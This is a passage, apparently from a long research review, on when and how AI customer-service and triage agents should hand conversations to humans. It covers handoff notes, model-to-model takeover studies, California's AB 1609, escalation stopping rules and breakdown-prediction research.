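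Ward patients are also already in the hospital, so nobody has to persuade them to come, and the response team can walk to the bed. A caller may lose trust and hang up while there is still time to treat the illness. The 16 percent reduction in deaths therefore can't be used to estimate what earlier handoffs from a chatbot would achieve.

The way Kaiser handled the alerts is easier to copy. Its software didn't need to be right every time, because nurses checked the alerts before they reached anyone at the hospital, and the nurses had a team to call. A triage agent could use the cautious rule from the earlier example if nurses could review its handoffs as quickly as Kaiser's did, but without enough nurses the rule would create a longer queue.

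An agent could also imitate the repeated measurements. After telling someone to check their blood sugar or see whether the inhaler works, it could arrange to ask for the result an hour later, or sooner if the illness might progress faster, and have a nurse phone anyone who doesn't reply. The agent would then have a second measurement of the illness, and it would find out which patients had stopped following the advice while a human could still reach them.

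## What does the human who takes over need?

A nurse who phones a patient at the right moment can still fail to help if she doesn't know what the agent has already advised. In the refund chat, the worker took over early, but the repair also depended on the worker being able to open the order, find the service fee that the customer hadn't claimed, and refund it. Someone who took over in the same round without access to the order or permission to give a refund might only have apologized again.

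On Taobao, customers gave lower ratings when workers stepped in early and unprompted than after a fully human chat, although the workers may have picked difficult chats to take over.

### What the newcomer has to know

The newcomer needs to know what the person wants, what the AI has tried and promised, why the handoff is happening, and what state the person is in. For the refund chat, a useful note could have been very short:

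| Item | Refund chat |
|---|---|
| Goal | To find out why the refund was 598 when the payment was 653 |
| Steps tried | The AI confirmed that the refund had gone through |
| Promises and assurances | The AI told the customer there was no issue with the refund |
| Reason for the handoff | The AI answered a different question |
| The person's state | Puzzled and mildly annoyed |

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), which proposes an agent that predicts its own failures, has a similar list. The agent would hand over the full chat log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed, and a summary of what it was trying to do and why it stopped. Promises made in the conversation and the user's mood would appear only in the log, where a worker in a hurry could miss them.

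An AI that has misunderstood the customer may repeat the misunderstanding in its note. In the refund chat, it could have reported that the customer wanted to know whether the refund had gone through. Quoting the customer's question would let the worker spot the mistake.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) gives a sample note for one coding agent taking over from another. One part lists recorded facts, such as which files the first agent changed and which test failed last. The other part is the first agent's own account, including what it is unsure of and what it would try next. Customer service notes need the same separation, because an AI's statement that it issued a refund is weaker evidence than an entry in the payment system.

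### Checking that the human has understood

Commercial systems already pass on some context. According to Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send the human the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can hand over to a colleague with an AI-written summary of what it attempted, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. Zhu and colleagues found no description of anyone testing whether the human understood this context.

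In a proposed "tested handover", the people taking over explain the task, apply what they know to it and identify what remains unresolved. Those who proposed it developed the idea for teams that take over complex work and haven't measured its effect.

Hospitals have studied a similar handoff, in which a doctor whose shift is ending passes on patients they may have treated all day. The I-PASS program is named for the five things these handoffs should include: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

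Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied I-PASS among doctors in training at nine hospitals. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the program began.

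The researchers compared each hospital before and after the program, so other improvements may have contributed. But injuries that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better communication made the difference. The hospitals also introduced training and observation with the checklist, so the study can't show how much the restating step achieved by itself.

In a chat, the AI handing over may have caused the problem, so it is better to check the facts with the customer. The worker could start by writing that the customer paid 653, received 598 and wants to know about the missing 55, and then ask whether that is right. This takes one message and gives the customer an early chance to correct a misunderstanding. No published trial appears to have tested this check in handoffs from an AI.

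### The full history or a summary?

A worker could receive the whole transcript, a summary or both. The best controlled evidence on this choice comes from experiments in which one AI model takes over another's unfinished work. These results are only an analogy for a human taking over, because models don't have to calm anyone down or handle several chats at once.

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a cheaper model start programming tasks and a stronger one finish them. They fixed seven switch points in advance, based on how long the cheaper model usually took, so its difficulties didn't determine when the handoff happened. They also ran each model alone on the same tasks. For each kind of handoff, they calculated

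share of the gap recovered = (handoff − weaker model alone) / (stronger model alone − weaker model alone)

where each term is the share of tasks solved.

Anthropic's weaker Claude model solved 60.7 percent of the tasks alone, and the stronger one solved 79.2 percent. When the stronger model took over with the full history, the pair solved 69.2 percent, so the handoff recovered slightly less than half of the gap. With OpenAI's GPT models, the handoff recovered 36 percent of the gap.

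The stronger models did better without the history. When they received only the task and the partly edited files, the share recovered rose to 64 percent for Claude and 84 percent for GPT. The first model's wrong ideas may have misled the second. For Claude, throwing away the first model's work and starting again would have cost $0.90 per task instead of $1.61.

Removing the history had the opposite effect when the stronger model went first. The recovery rate fell from 50 to 28 percent for Claude and from 79 to 53 percent for GPT. A history seems to help when the predecessor was competent and hinder otherwise.

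This isn't a reason to hide the transcript from a customer service worker. In the programming tasks, the newcomer always had a complete description of the problem, while a customer's description is scattered through the chat. When Ganz and colleagues used tasks whose requirements arrived a few at a time, the stronger Claude model recovered 86 percent of the gap when given the full history. They didn't test removing the history from those tasks, which would probably have removed some of the requirements too.

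*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to customer service. In some, the first agent had already completed an operation in a simulated order service, such as changing an address, and the second had to avoid repeating it. The researchers compared an organized note of facts, commitments and completed actions with an equally long excerpt from the end of the transcript. The note worked better for five of six models, and the full history worked better than either for all six. Even with the full history, the best model met every requirement in only 57.9 percent of tasks.

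Whoever takes over doesn't have to read the history first. *AgentBaton* (2026) reports that when a stronger model took over, putting the history in a log file generally worked at least as well as putting it directly in the model's context, and usually cost less.

For a human, the nearest equivalent is a short note with a link to the transcript. The replies in an average Taobao chat came to about 200 words, which takes most people nearly a minute to read. After a takeover, workers answered in about 20 seconds on average, often with two other chats open, so many probably had no time to read everything first.

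### Permission to fix the problem

A worker who understands the problem also needs the means to solve it. At Taobao, standard procedures applied whether the AI or a human finished a chat. If the procedures didn't allow a refund, a worker could explain this more kindly than the AI but couldn't change the answer. Some customers who came back after an emotional escalation may have had a problem the worker wasn't allowed to solve, but Wang and colleagues don't report which remedies workers could offer.

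Companies have reasons to limit what one worker can give away. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a proposal for recording work shared by people and AI agents, describes a refund case with two limits. The agent proposes a credit above the first limit, so a human has to review it. The reviewer changes the amount to one above the second limit, so another reviewer has to agree.

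Such checks can prevent fraud and costly mistakes, but each one makes the customer wait. In the refund chat, a worker who could approve only 50 would have needed someone else's permission to refund the missing 55. The software could avoid this by comparing the amount in dispute with each worker's limit before choosing who takes over. Shahid and colleagues work for Brightbeam AI, the company behind the protocol, and report no data on whether it improves outcomes.

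### The load of an angry customer

Customer anger also slows workers down, as Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues found in *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (2021). Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a chat that starts to go badly can keep getting worse. A slow reply may annoy the customer further, which makes the next reply harder to write.

A company that counts only open chats will therefore underestimate the work of taking over from a failed AI. It could count an emotional escalation as two chats, or stop sending the worker new chats until the escalated one is over. On Taobao, where workers put less effort into these chats, extra time might have helped, but only if the workers had reason to think the effort was worthwhile. AI-suggested replies are another option, since at the meal subscription company they helped most when customers were unhappy when the human took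 over.

### Specialists or mixed jobs?

A company can have some workers do nothing but supervise the AI, or spread the supervision among workers who also handle their own chats. Wang and colleagues discuss both arrangements, but Alibaba tested only the second.

Specialists might notice trouble sooner and be more willing to step in. They would also get more practice than Alibaba's 302 treated workers, who each supervised only about two AI chats a day (a little over 11,000 in total over 17 days). But specialists could lose touch with ordinary customer problems, and they would spend much of their time with people the AI had already frustrated. The average treated worker received an emotional escalation about once every five days. If ten specialists had shared all these escalations, each would have had nearly six a day.

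In the mixed arrangement, workers' other chats improved slightly, and workers spent six seconds less away from them than the usual total of about 213. Wang and colleagues see this improvement as a benefit of mixed jobs, but it could come from having less work. The experiment had no group of specialists for comparison, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The balance between this benefit and the harm in AI chats depends on how many chats the AI handles. Ratings rose by 0.091 points in the workers' other chats and fell by 0.412 in the AI-eligible ones. If s is the AI-eligible share of all chats, then

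average change in rating = 0.091 × (1 − s) − 0.412 × s

At Taobao's share of 5.8 percent, this gives a gain of about 0.06 points. The gain disappears when the share reaches 18 percent. Both effects would probably change as the AI took on more work, so 18 percent isn't a forecast. But the calculation shows why Taobao's overall ratings held up in the experiment and why a company that gives most of its chats to an AI shouldn't expect the same.

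Rotating workers through supervision for a few hours at a time might combine some advantages of the two arrangements, but the experiment provides no evidence on that either.

### Telling customers about the humans

Customers behave differently when they know people are involved. In *More Than a Bot?* (2023), Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues report a field experiment on a service in which employees worked behind a chatbot. When the company disclosed this, customers wrote in a style closer to the one they would use with a person. The researchers attribute the change to customers' concern about the impression they were making. The chatbot could then handle fewer requests, so more went to the employees.

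Disclosure may therefore make customers easier to talk to while giving the workers more to do. The increase in work is probably smaller now, because large language models understand natural phrasing much better than earlier chatbots did. Companies still have a reason to plan for extra demand when they advertise that humans are available.

Customers also need to know when the human has arrived. At the meal subscription company, customers the chatbot had misunderstood suspected that a human who replied quickly was another bot. Restating the customer's problem would give some proof that the worker had read the conversation, which a name and a greeting don't.

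### California's right to a human

None of this helps if no human is available. A California law, AB 1609, will require large companies to provide a human when a customer asks, starting January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally and customers with a California account address. During regular business hours, customers must have a simple way to request a human wherever the company provides customer service. The company must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

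- connect the customer with a human within 15 minutes of the request;
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day.

After the connection, the company must also try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. The deadline doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care or billing, so the law won't cover many of the medical conversations where time matters most.

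Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company can meet the good-faith requirement by following commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so one missed deadline on a busy day isn't necessarily a violation.

The law is weaker on what the human can do. A customer service agent only has to be a natural person who provides service or support on the company's behalf. In a June 2026 letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots*, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked whether any live representative would count or only one able to resolve the issue. The enacted text doesn't require the agent to be able to resolve the issue or the company to pass on the conversation. A customer could therefore reach a human in 14 minutes and have to start again with someone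 who can't approve a refund.

### Demand at peak times

Business groups mainly objected to the deadlines. CalChamber warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times, and that rigid limits could keep them from prioritizing urgent calls. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) made a similar point in March about an earlier draft with a five-minute limit.

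Suppose the longest acceptable wait is 15 minutes, each worker can handle six customers an hour, and 90 customers ask for a human during one busy hour. With ten workers, 30 customers are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of them waits 30 minutes. Twelve workers would be enough to keep the longest wait to 15 minutes, and 15 would eliminate the queue. Random surges would raise these numbers somewhat.

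The company could also keep ten workers and offer some customers appointments. This answers much of the objection about peak demand and lets companies put urgent requests first. But for an angry customer in the middle of a chat, an appointment the next day may be a poor substitute. Even 15 minutes is about twice as long as an average Taobao chat.

Reason Foundation's point about enforcement still applies. Neither the draft nor the enacted text requires companies to record how long customers waited. Prosecutors may have to rely on complaints, which people who give up quietly are unlikely to make.

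### New York City and the European Union

New York City proposed a different kind of rule in October 2026. It would require companies to disclose that a customer service system is automated and let customers choose a person instead, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The systems would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant answers or sending people to useless menus. Failing to disclose the automation clearly at the start would count as a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

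European Union law has long focused on whether consumers can reach a trader at all. The Consumer Rights Directive requires companies that sell at a distance to provide a phone number and an email address, but it doesn't set a deadline for reaching a person. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a way to contact them that isn't solely automated. The rules for financial services sold at a distance go further. Since June 2026, a consumer dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot has been able to ask for a human before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterward.

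### People who never ask

A right that depends on a request doesn't help people who leave without making one. The refund customer complained about the money but didn't ask for a person, so under a law like California's, the AI could have kept insisting there was no issue. A patient who gives one-word answers, or who doesn't realize that chest pain is urgent, may not ask either.

New York's proposal could reach some of these people. According to *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026), a company would have to connect customers to a human quickly if its chatbot couldn't fulfill their requests. The company would then need a way to recognize when the chatbot was failing, even if the customer hadn't said so.

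## How should an agent weigh handing off now against one more turn?

When a customer hasn't asked for a human, the agent has to decide after each message whether to hand off or try again. Researchers call a rule for making this choice a stopping rule. Handing off takes a worker's time. Another try takes almost no resources and may solve the problem, but it may also leave the customer harder to help.

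### A single decision

The choice is simplest when there is no next turn. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that has made a prediction, such as whether a lender will approve a loan. The agent can act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. Passing it on costs the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, but an error costs more than the person's time would have. If p is the chance that the agent is right, then

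expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of an error

Escalating is cheaper when the human's time costs less than this. Rearranging gives the rule:

escalate if p < 1 − (cost of human time / cost of an error)

Suppose the human's time costs $5 and an error costs $20. The agent should then act if its chance of being right is above 75 percent and escalate if it is below. At 80 percent, the expected cost of an error is $4, which is less than the cost of the human's time. At 70 percent, it is $6, so the agent should escalate.

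This works only if the agent estimates p accurately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. If an agent overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points, it won't escalate until its true chance falls below 65 percent. At a true chance of 68 percent, it would act at an expected cost of $6.40, when escalating would have cost $5. Language models also differ widely in the thresholds they apply when they aren't given one.

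The rule assumes that the costs are fixed and that the human always supplies the right answer. But a worker who takes over a conversation may fail too. If the worker succeeds with probability r, the rule becomes

escalate if p < r − (cost of human time / cost of an error)

With r at 0.9, the threshold in the example falls from 75 to 65 percent. When the human is less reliable, it is worthwhile for the agent to try another turn more often. This version still treats r as fixed, although a failed attempt by the agent may lower it.

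### When a failed turn makes repair harder

The following model adds that effect. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from a published study. Let V be the value of a solved case, c the cost of a human, and p the chance that the AI solves the case in the next turn. Recoverability is r if the human takes over now and r' if the human takes over after one more failed turn. Then

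value of handing off now = rV − c

value of one more turn = pV + (1 − p)(r'V − c)

In the second formula, the AI either solves the case and saves the cost of the human, or fails and hands off. Continuing is better when the second value is higher, which simplifies to

p(V − r'V + c) > (r − r')V

An agent should multiply its chance of succeeding on one more turn by the benefit of solving the case without a human, then weigh the result against how much harder a failed turn would make it for a human to repair the conversation.

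With V = 10, c = 2 and r = 0.9, the AI needs these chances of success to justify another turn:

| Recoverability after a failed turn | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Anything above zero |
| 0.8 | Above 25% |
| 0.6 | Above 50% |

The cost of the human matters less when more is at stake. If c is tiny compared with V, the AI needs a chance of success above (r − r')/(1 − r') to justify another turn, which is 50 percent when r' is 0.8 and 75 percent when r' is 0.6. A medical agent should therefore hand off sooner than a shopping agent, even if a failed turn lowers recoverability by the same amount.

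The model leaves out the customer's time. If another turn counts as a loss of 0.3 to the customer on the same scale as V, the AI needs at least a 10 percent chance of success even when recoverability doesn't fall. The model also assumes that people can tell whether the AI has succeeded. A patient who accepts false reassurance may leave, and then no human can help. To allow for this, p has to be the chance of actually solving the problem, and r' has to account for the people who leave.

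### Technical and emotional breakdowns

Recoverability probably falls slowly after a technical breakdown, as the Taobao results suggest, so an agent can reasonably try again if it has a real chance of success. But if it cannot do what the customer wants, p is zero and another turn only wastes time.

An emotional breakdown gives the agent two reasons to hand off. The conversation may quickly become harder to repair, and the AI's chance of success is probably low because the customer is often upset about answers that have already failed.

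The model has a less obvious consequence too. The urgency of a handoff depends on how fast recoverability is falling, which isn't the same as how low it is. Imagine a chat in which it falls slowly, then sharply, then slowly again:

| Failed turns so far | Recoverability now | Chance of success needed for one more turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 6% |
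| 4 | 0.35 | |

The handoff is most urgent after the first failed turn, just before recoverability drops from 0.85 to 0.60. After three failures, most of the recoverability is already lost, and even a 10 percent chance of success would justify another try, although an AI that has failed three times may not have that chance. A monitor that waits for angry words could easily raise its alert after the steepest drop. This fits the argument that Taobao's emotional alerts came too late, but the shape of the curve is only an assumption.

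Recoverability also depends on the worker. If workers try less hard when they see little chance of recovery, as Wang and colleagues suggest, their pessimism lowers that chance further. A company might then raise recoverability by supporting its workers better, without changing the agent.

Looking only one turn ahead can lead an agent to hand off too soon. Suppose the agent has to ask for an order number before it can do anything else. It can't solve the case in that turn, so the one-turn model favors a handoff if recoverability would fall at all. But the agent would have an 80 percent chance of solving the case in the next turn, and recoverability would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8 over the two turns. With the same V and c, handing off now is worth 7 and continuing for both turns is worth 9.2.

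### The wait for an operator

Microsoft researchers included the wait for a human operator in this kind of decision nearly twenty years ago. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied VoiceDialer, a speech system that connected callers to people in the company's directory. The system recognized the name and connected the caller in 45 percent of about 60,000 logged sessions. Callers pressed a key for an operator in 25 percent of sessions and hung up in 13 percent. The system sent the rest to an operator because it had made too many mistakes or couldn't find the name.

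VoiceDialer allowed up to four steps before it gave up. Horvitz and Paek proposed comparing two expected times at each step:

time if the caller continues = remaining time with the system + (chance of needing an operator anyway × time to get help from an operator)

time if the system transfers the caller now = time to get help from an operator

Suppose the system needs another 20 seconds and has a 50 percent chance of success. If getting help from an operator takes 30 seconds, continuing takes 35 seconds on average, so the system should transfer the caller. If getting help takes 60 seconds, continuing takes 50 on average, so the system should keep trying.

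The researchers tested the policy by replaying logged calls with different assumed waits. Of the callers who eventually asked for an operator, the policy would have transferred all before they asked if there were no wait, and fewer as the wait grew. Transfers also shortened the average call in the simulations.

But no real callers experienced the policy, and Horvitz and Paek assumed that operators always gave the right help and that a single transfer didn't noticeably lengthen the queue. Paek and Horvitz (2004) had earlier combined predictions of failed calls with models of call volume and service time in *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*.

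A long queue can be a reason to hand off later or sooner. If the aim is to save time, a long wait is a reason to let the agent keep trying. But a customer may get angrier or a patient sicker during the wait, so recoverability has to mean the chance of success when the human answers, which can be a reason to join the queue sooner. An agent could avoid much of this conflict by reserving a place in the queue and continuing to help until a human is free.

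Horvitz and Paek also outlined a fuller calculation that included the caller's frustration, the operator's cost and the cost of losing a caller. They lacked a model of how likely callers were to hang up while waiting, but expected this to depend on the length of the wait and earlier events in the call. Such a model would capture part of recoverability, since an operator can't help someone who has hung up.

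### Deferring before the harm appears

Horvitz and Paek described their rule as a greedy approximation because it checks only whether a transfer looks better now. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents a method for settings where either an AI or an expert chooses a patient's treatment at each step. The method instead compares deferring to the expert now with letting the AI choose now and possibly deferring later. It works backward from the last step, so the value of each choice includes any later deferrals.

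The method learns from past cases, which leave some doubt about how a patient will respond, so it samples many plausible models of that response. It defers when, in a large enough share of those models, the expert's choice is better by more than the penalty for deferring.

Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on an invented problem with eight states and 15 steps. One state was harmful and scored −5, while the others scored +1. In three earlier states, the AI made choices that raised the risk of reaching the harmful one, but nothing looked wrong yet because those states still scored +1. The full method deferred in those three states. A version that considered only the immediate score deferred after the patient had reached the harmful state.

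The table gives the scores on all four tests, where higher is better. The percentages show how often each method deferred at its best setting.

| Test | AI alone | Expert alone | Immediate score only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 (100%) | 8.03 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 (41%) | 36.93 (40%) |
| HIV records, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 (53%) | 14.79 (34%) |
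| HIV records, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |

Looking ahead made little difference in the diabetes simulator, where treatment effects appear quickly, but helped much more in the other tests, where harm took longer to show. An agent may likewise need more foresight when frustration or an illness is building unnoticed than when a customer asks for something it plainly can't do.

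These results come from simulations and old records, and the "expert" was a computer policy or a standard treatment. After deferring, the AI could also resume control at the next step, whereas a human who takes over a conversation usually finishes it.

### An AI that escalates to a stronger AI

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzes a smaller AI model that can pass a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. This decision is similar to handing a conversation to a human. As the smaller model writes, the system keeps updating its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the stronger model takes over.

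A simple version of the rule compares escalating now with letting the smaller model finish alone:

threshold = q − e/L + nk/L

Here q is the stronger model's chance of success, e is the cost of escalating, L is the cost of a wrong answer, n is the number of steps left, and k is the cost of each step. At the last step, n is zero and the threshold is the same as in the single decision with a fallible human.

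Shaikh's main simulation ran for 40 steps with q at 0.9, e at 0.15, L at 1 and k at 0.002, so the threshold started at about 0.83. Because the smaller model could solve only 60 percent of tasks, this rule escalated 62 percent of them at the first step. It gave too little weight to the evidence a few more steps would bring.

The optimal rule accounts for the value of that evidence. Its threshold stayed below 0.1 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. It escalated 40 percent of tasks instead of 68 percent, got 96.0 percent right instead of 93.4 percent, and used less compute.

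The best threshold can fall and then rise as a task goes on. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the best threshold stayed near 1 for the first 20 steps, so the smaller model should have escalated almost immediately. It then dipped to about 0.20 near step 37 and began to rise again. A constant threshold can still work well. In the main simulation, a well-chosen one led to correct results on 95.8 percent of tasks with the same amount of computing as the optimal rule.

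Bad estimates did more damage. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 70 percent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 percent chance. Shaikh proves that, under the simple rule, the extra loss from bad estimates is at most L times the average gap between the estimated chance and the best estimate the evidence allows.

In another simulation, Shaikh made some failing answers look like successful ones. Doing this to 30 percent of the failures lowered accuracy from 95.2 to 85.7 percent. The smaller model also escalated less often because it looked more likely to succeed.

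Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a more refined rule. The simulations support this once the rule is reasonably good, since a constant threshold lost only 0.2 percentage points compared with the optimal one. A poor rule can do much worse, as the simple version's 2.6-point loss shows. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. A model that gave every task a 60 percent chance of success would be perfectly calibrated if it solved 60 percent of them, but its estimates wouldn't show which tasks to escalate.

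Shaikh also tried a constant threshold with two real models on 257 programming tasks. Accuracy rose from 62.3 to 74.7 percent, and the two models together produced about as much text as the smaller one had alone, because the system abandoned failing answers early. The stronger model solved 80.9 percent of all the tasks but only 55.7 percent of those the smaller one had failed. A company could similarly overestimate recoverability if it relied on human workers' success in ordinary chats, since the chats an AI can't finish are probably harder.

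Shaikh's theory differs most from a human handoff in assuming that q, the stronger model's chance of success, is the same after step 30 as after step 1. If q fell by just one percentage point per step, each step of delay would add a loss of 0.01 on every task that the smaller model later escalated. That is five times the computing cost of a step in the main simulation, so the very low early thresholds would probably delay escalation too long.

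### Nobody has measured recoverability turn by turn

No published study appears to have measured how a human's chance of repairing the conversation changes with each turn the agent waits before handing off. The Taobao data can't show this, because the monitors and the workers determined when each handoff happened.

The closest evidence comes from handoffs between AI models. Ganz and colleagues also compared early and late handoffs in their programming tasks. This table shows how much of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model the handoff recovered:

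| Models and what the stronger one received | Early handoff | Late handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, full history | 57% | 39% |
| Claude, edited files only | 69% | 60% |
| GPT, full history | 44% | 30% |
| GPT, edited files only | 87% | 82% |

Later handoffs recovered less in every case, but the drop was smaller when the stronger model didn't receive the history. Some of the apparent loss of recoverability may therefore come from the inherited history. Recoverability also doesn't fall at the same rate in every kind of task. In conversations where the requirements arrived a few at a time, the timing of the handoff made little difference to quality.

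When researchers can replay a task, they can measure something similar at each step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes 47 failed runs by coding agents, with repeated attempts to continue from earlier steps. The decisive step came a median of 28 percent of the way through the run, and the point of no return a median of six steps later. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the idea to robots in a simulator, with four new attempts from each saved moment.

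Both studies measured whether the same AI could still succeed, but a human taking over may have different chances. To measure those, researchers would need a trial that randomizes when the handoff happens, because they can't reset a customer's mood to what it was in round 3 and try again.

An AI can sometimes decide without a precise measurement of recoverability. In the earlier example with V = 10, c = 2 and r = 0.9, an AI with a 10 percent chance of success should hand off if another failure would lower recoverability below about 0.87. An AI with a 70 percent chance should continue unless a failure would lower recoverability below 0.2. A wrong guess about recoverability is most likely to change the decision when the AI's chance of success is between 10 and 70 percent.

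## Can a breakdown be seen coming?

To use a stopping rule, an agent has to estimate its chance of success during the conversation. Alibaba's monitors looked for trouble in the customer's wording and requests. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least the early 2000s, when many callers talked to phone systems that often misheard them.

### AT&T's phone calls

In *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2002), Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues studied 4,692 calls to How May I Help You, a speech system that AT&T tested on real customers. The system sorted requests into 14 tasks, such as placing a calling-card call or giving credit for a misdialed number, and sent anything else to an operator. A human agent monitored every call and could take over.

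The researchers counted a call as problematic if the caller hung up, the human agent took over, or the system carried out the wrong task. A program then learned if-then rules for predicting such calls from the first one or two exchanges. The rules used details the system recorded automatically, such as how long the caller spoke and the system's confidence score for the request. Put roughly, one rule predicted trouble if the system recognized nothing in the second exchange.

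Always predicting success would have been right for 67 percent of calls. The rules were right for about 70 percent after one exchange and 80 percent after two. Nearly all the calls ended within five exchanges, so a warning after two came fairly late in many of them.

| Outcome of the call | Test calls | Flagged after two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| The system completed the right task | 582 | 34 (6%) |
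| The caller hung up | 73 | 47 (64%) |
| The human agent took over | 104 | 61 (59%) |
| The system completed the wrong task | 108 | 34 (31%) |

The rules did worst when the system completed the wrong task. One caller wanted to know the amount of a bill, but the system asked for phone numbers and placed a call. The caller cooperated, so the system had little sign that anything was wrong.

To test whether wrong-task calls had been too rare in the training data, Walker and colleagues trained another version on equal numbers of wrong-task and successful calls. It flagged 79 percent of the wrong-task calls, and the researchers concluded that these calls were not inherently harder to predict. But it also flagged 39 percent of the successful ones. A standard measure called d′, the distance between two groups on a detector's scale in standard deviations, is about 1.1 for both versions. The second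 version was therefore no better at telling the calls apart and only raised alerts more readily.

The system would have benefited more from better detection of its own misunderstandings. When the researchers gave the rules hand-checked labels showing whether the system had understood each utterance, accuracy after two exchanges rose from 79 to 86 percent.

### Breakdown detection challenges

Other researchers have asked more narrowly whether a chatbot's latest message has broken the conversation. Teams compete to detect this in the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenges. *ChatChecker* (2025) lists the three labels from the fifth challenge, which describe whether the conversation is easy to continue after a chatbot's message, difficult to continue smoothly, or difficult to continue at all.

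For the 2017 challenge, 30 people labeled each message, according to *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020). By majority vote, 41 percent of the messages in the English data were breakdowns and another 25 percent were possible breakdowns.

In *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025) give the example of a chatbot that says it is nice to go shopping alone and, two messages later, that it is fun to go with somebody. They trained a small language model to spot such problems and passed cases to larger models only when necessary, which cut the running cost by 54 percent.

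These detectors recognize a bad message after the chatbot has produced it. That can be useful, but people often recover from a bad message by restating what they want. To decide on a handoff, an agent also needs to estimate how likely the whole conversation is to fail.

### Few telling messages, and late ones

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final outcome of customer support chats, appointment bookings, conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, and two sets of tasks performed by AI agents.

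The first analysis examined where the signs of failure appeared. Three language models read 100 failed cases from each set and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. The table counts a turn as highly relevant if its average rating was at least 4.

| Cases | Highly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
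| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% |
| Charity donations | 9.0% | 59% |
| Tasks using apps | 11.3% | 63% |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 9.5% | 69% |

The median support chat had 53 messages. By these averages, a failed chat of that length would have two or three highly relevant messages, with the first around message 39.

In one failed support chat, a customer couldn't find the option to add an item. The agent asked for the customer's opinion of the product, asked twice more for feedback, and then recommended a direct support line. In message 35, with the original problem still unsolved, the customer wrote, "why would I need that?" Each of the agent's questions was harmless on its own, and it became clear that the chat was going wrong only as they accumulated.

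A human rated 50 of the cases and found a similar pattern. But the raters knew how each case had ended, and a message can look important in hindsight even if it wasn't a useful warning at the time. Many weak signs could also add up to a useful forecast before any single message stands out. The agent in the example appears to be human, so chats with an AI may fail in different ways.

### How a monitor learns from outcomes alone

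Companies usually know whether a chat ended in success, but seldom have labels showing which message caused the trouble. Baidya and colleagues therefore trained their monitor using only the final outcomes. It works as follows:

1. An existing language model turns the recent conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the monitor does this again after every turn.
2. A small neural network makes a running forecast. During training, it sees every partial conversation together with the eventual outcome, so even the greeting in a failed chat counts as an example of failure.
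3. A second model gives each turn a risk score and an attention weight, which determines how much that turn counts. The weights add up to 1.
4. The full set of weights is available only after the chat ends. Another network therefore learns to estimate each weight from the conversation so far.
5. A final network combines the running forecast with the ten largest turn contributions so far and the time elapsed. The result is the estimated chance of failure.

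In the third step, the prediction for a whole conversation is

chance of failure = sum over all turns of (attention weight × risk score)

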